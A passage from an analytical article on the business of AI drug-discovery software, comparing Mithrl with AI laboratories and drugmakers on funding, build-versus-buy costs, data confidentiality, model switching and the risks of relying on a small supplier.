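| Builds predictive models | Rivercell | $25 million seed round, October |
| | Biohub (nonprofit) | $1.8 billion in cash, data and other support, October |
| Develops its own drugs | Enveda | $311 million, September |
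| | Isomorphic Labs | $2.1 billion in May and $5 billion in November |

Isomorphic's two rounds total 355 times as much as Mithrl's, mostly because Isomorphic develops drugs and has to pay for clinical trials, while Mithrl sells software. A successful drug can also earn its owner billions of dollars a year. Mithrl has less to gain from any one discovery because its customers keep the drugs and patents that its software helps them find.

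### Buying, building or using an AI laboratory

Some drugmakers have the money and staff to build their own systems. 2 Minute Medicine's *2MM AI Roundup* (2026) covered Eli Lilly and Nvidia's plan for a $1 billion AI laboratory, and AstraZeneca's purchase of Modella, which brought AI for cancer research in-house. Roche's subsidiary Genentech had already developed its own algorithms when it agreed to work with Nvidia, according to pharmaphorum's *Genentech, NVIDIA partner on ‘lab-in-a-loop’ AI platform*. If Ganesh is right that Roche also works with Mithrl, a company that builds some systems can still buy others.

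Building has also become easier. The venture capital firm a16z says that biotech and drug companies have adopted Biomni, the free research agent from Stanford. Two of its creators, Kexin Huang and Yuanhao Qu, have founded Phylo to develop the idea further, so Mithrl now has both a free alternative and a commercial competitor.

A company that builds its own system has the most control over its data, but only if it also runs the AI models itself. Otherwise it has to send some text to a frontier model, as Mithrl's customers do. The three options differ more in who else could benefit from seeing a company's plans. Anthropic now has its own drug programs, so a drugmaker might hesitate to show its unpublished targets to a possible competitor, even with a contract that restricts how Anthropic uses them. Mithrl has a real advantage here because it has no drugs of its own, although the nine large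 drugmakers that already pay Anthropic evidently don't consider the conflict serious enough to stay away.

An independent supplier also makes it easier to switch between models. Mithrl's harness works with models from several developers, while a customer of one AI laboratory would have to connect another laboratory's models itself. Novo Nordisk's use of both suppliers suggests that large companies can do this. But a drugmaker may find it hard to leave Mithrl, because after three years its findings, corrections and audit records might all be in Mithrl's knowledge graph. Before signing, the drugmaker should make sure that it can export them, with their sources and experimental conditions, in a format that other software can read.

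Whether it is cheaper to buy or build depends on the size of the buyer, as some invented prices illustrate. Suppose an in-house system needs five engineers at $250,000 each, or $1.25 million a year. If Mithrl charges $500,000 and the customer needs one employee to manage the system, buying costs $750,000 and saves $500,000 a year. Now suppose a large drugmaker has ten research departments and Mithrl charges $500,000 for each, or $5 million in total. The drugmaker could hire ten engineers for $2.5 million and save half. It would have to pay for its use of frontier models in either case. The difficulty for Mithrl is that the customers who could pay it the most also have the strongest reason to build their own system.

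Drugmakers have to pay for scientists' time whichever option they choose. Axios reported when GPT-Rosalind came out that OpenAI presents its life sciences models as supporting expert judgment and real experiments, not replacing them. A cheaper system could easily cost more overall if scientists have to spend more time checking its output.

The most obvious risk of choosing Mithrl is depending on a small supplier. If the company closed, the software in a customer's cloud might keep running for a while, but nobody would add new papers, fix security problems or adapt it to new models. A customer can reduce this risk with a contract that gives it the source code if Mithrl fails. Another company might also buy Mithrl, as OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio. If the buyer were an AI laboratory, customers could lose the ability to choose between models, which had attracted them to Mithrl. Mithrl also depends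 on OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply frontier models it uses and sell competing products.

Still, drugmakers buy from independent AI companies. Bioptimus' web page *Building the World Model of Biology* claims that 16 of the 20 largest drug companies trust its products. "Trust" may include small trials, but the figure suggests that a young company can at least get large drugmakers to try its products. Mithrl's best prospects are probably biotech companies with plenty of omics data and few programmers, and individual teams at large drugmakers that cannot wait for their own engineers.

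Ganesh's forecast that none of the twenty largest drugmakers will be "AI-native" within five years is only limited evidence that they will buy from Mithrl. Ganesh does not define the term, and Obvious profits if others believe that drugmakers need Mithrl. The forecast may well be right, since companies with tens of thousands of employees change slowly. But a drugmaker that is not built around AI can still buy Claude or GPT-Rosalind, or hire a few engineers to connect them to its data. The forecast also runs until June 2031, more than two years after Mithrl expects to have spent its $20 million.
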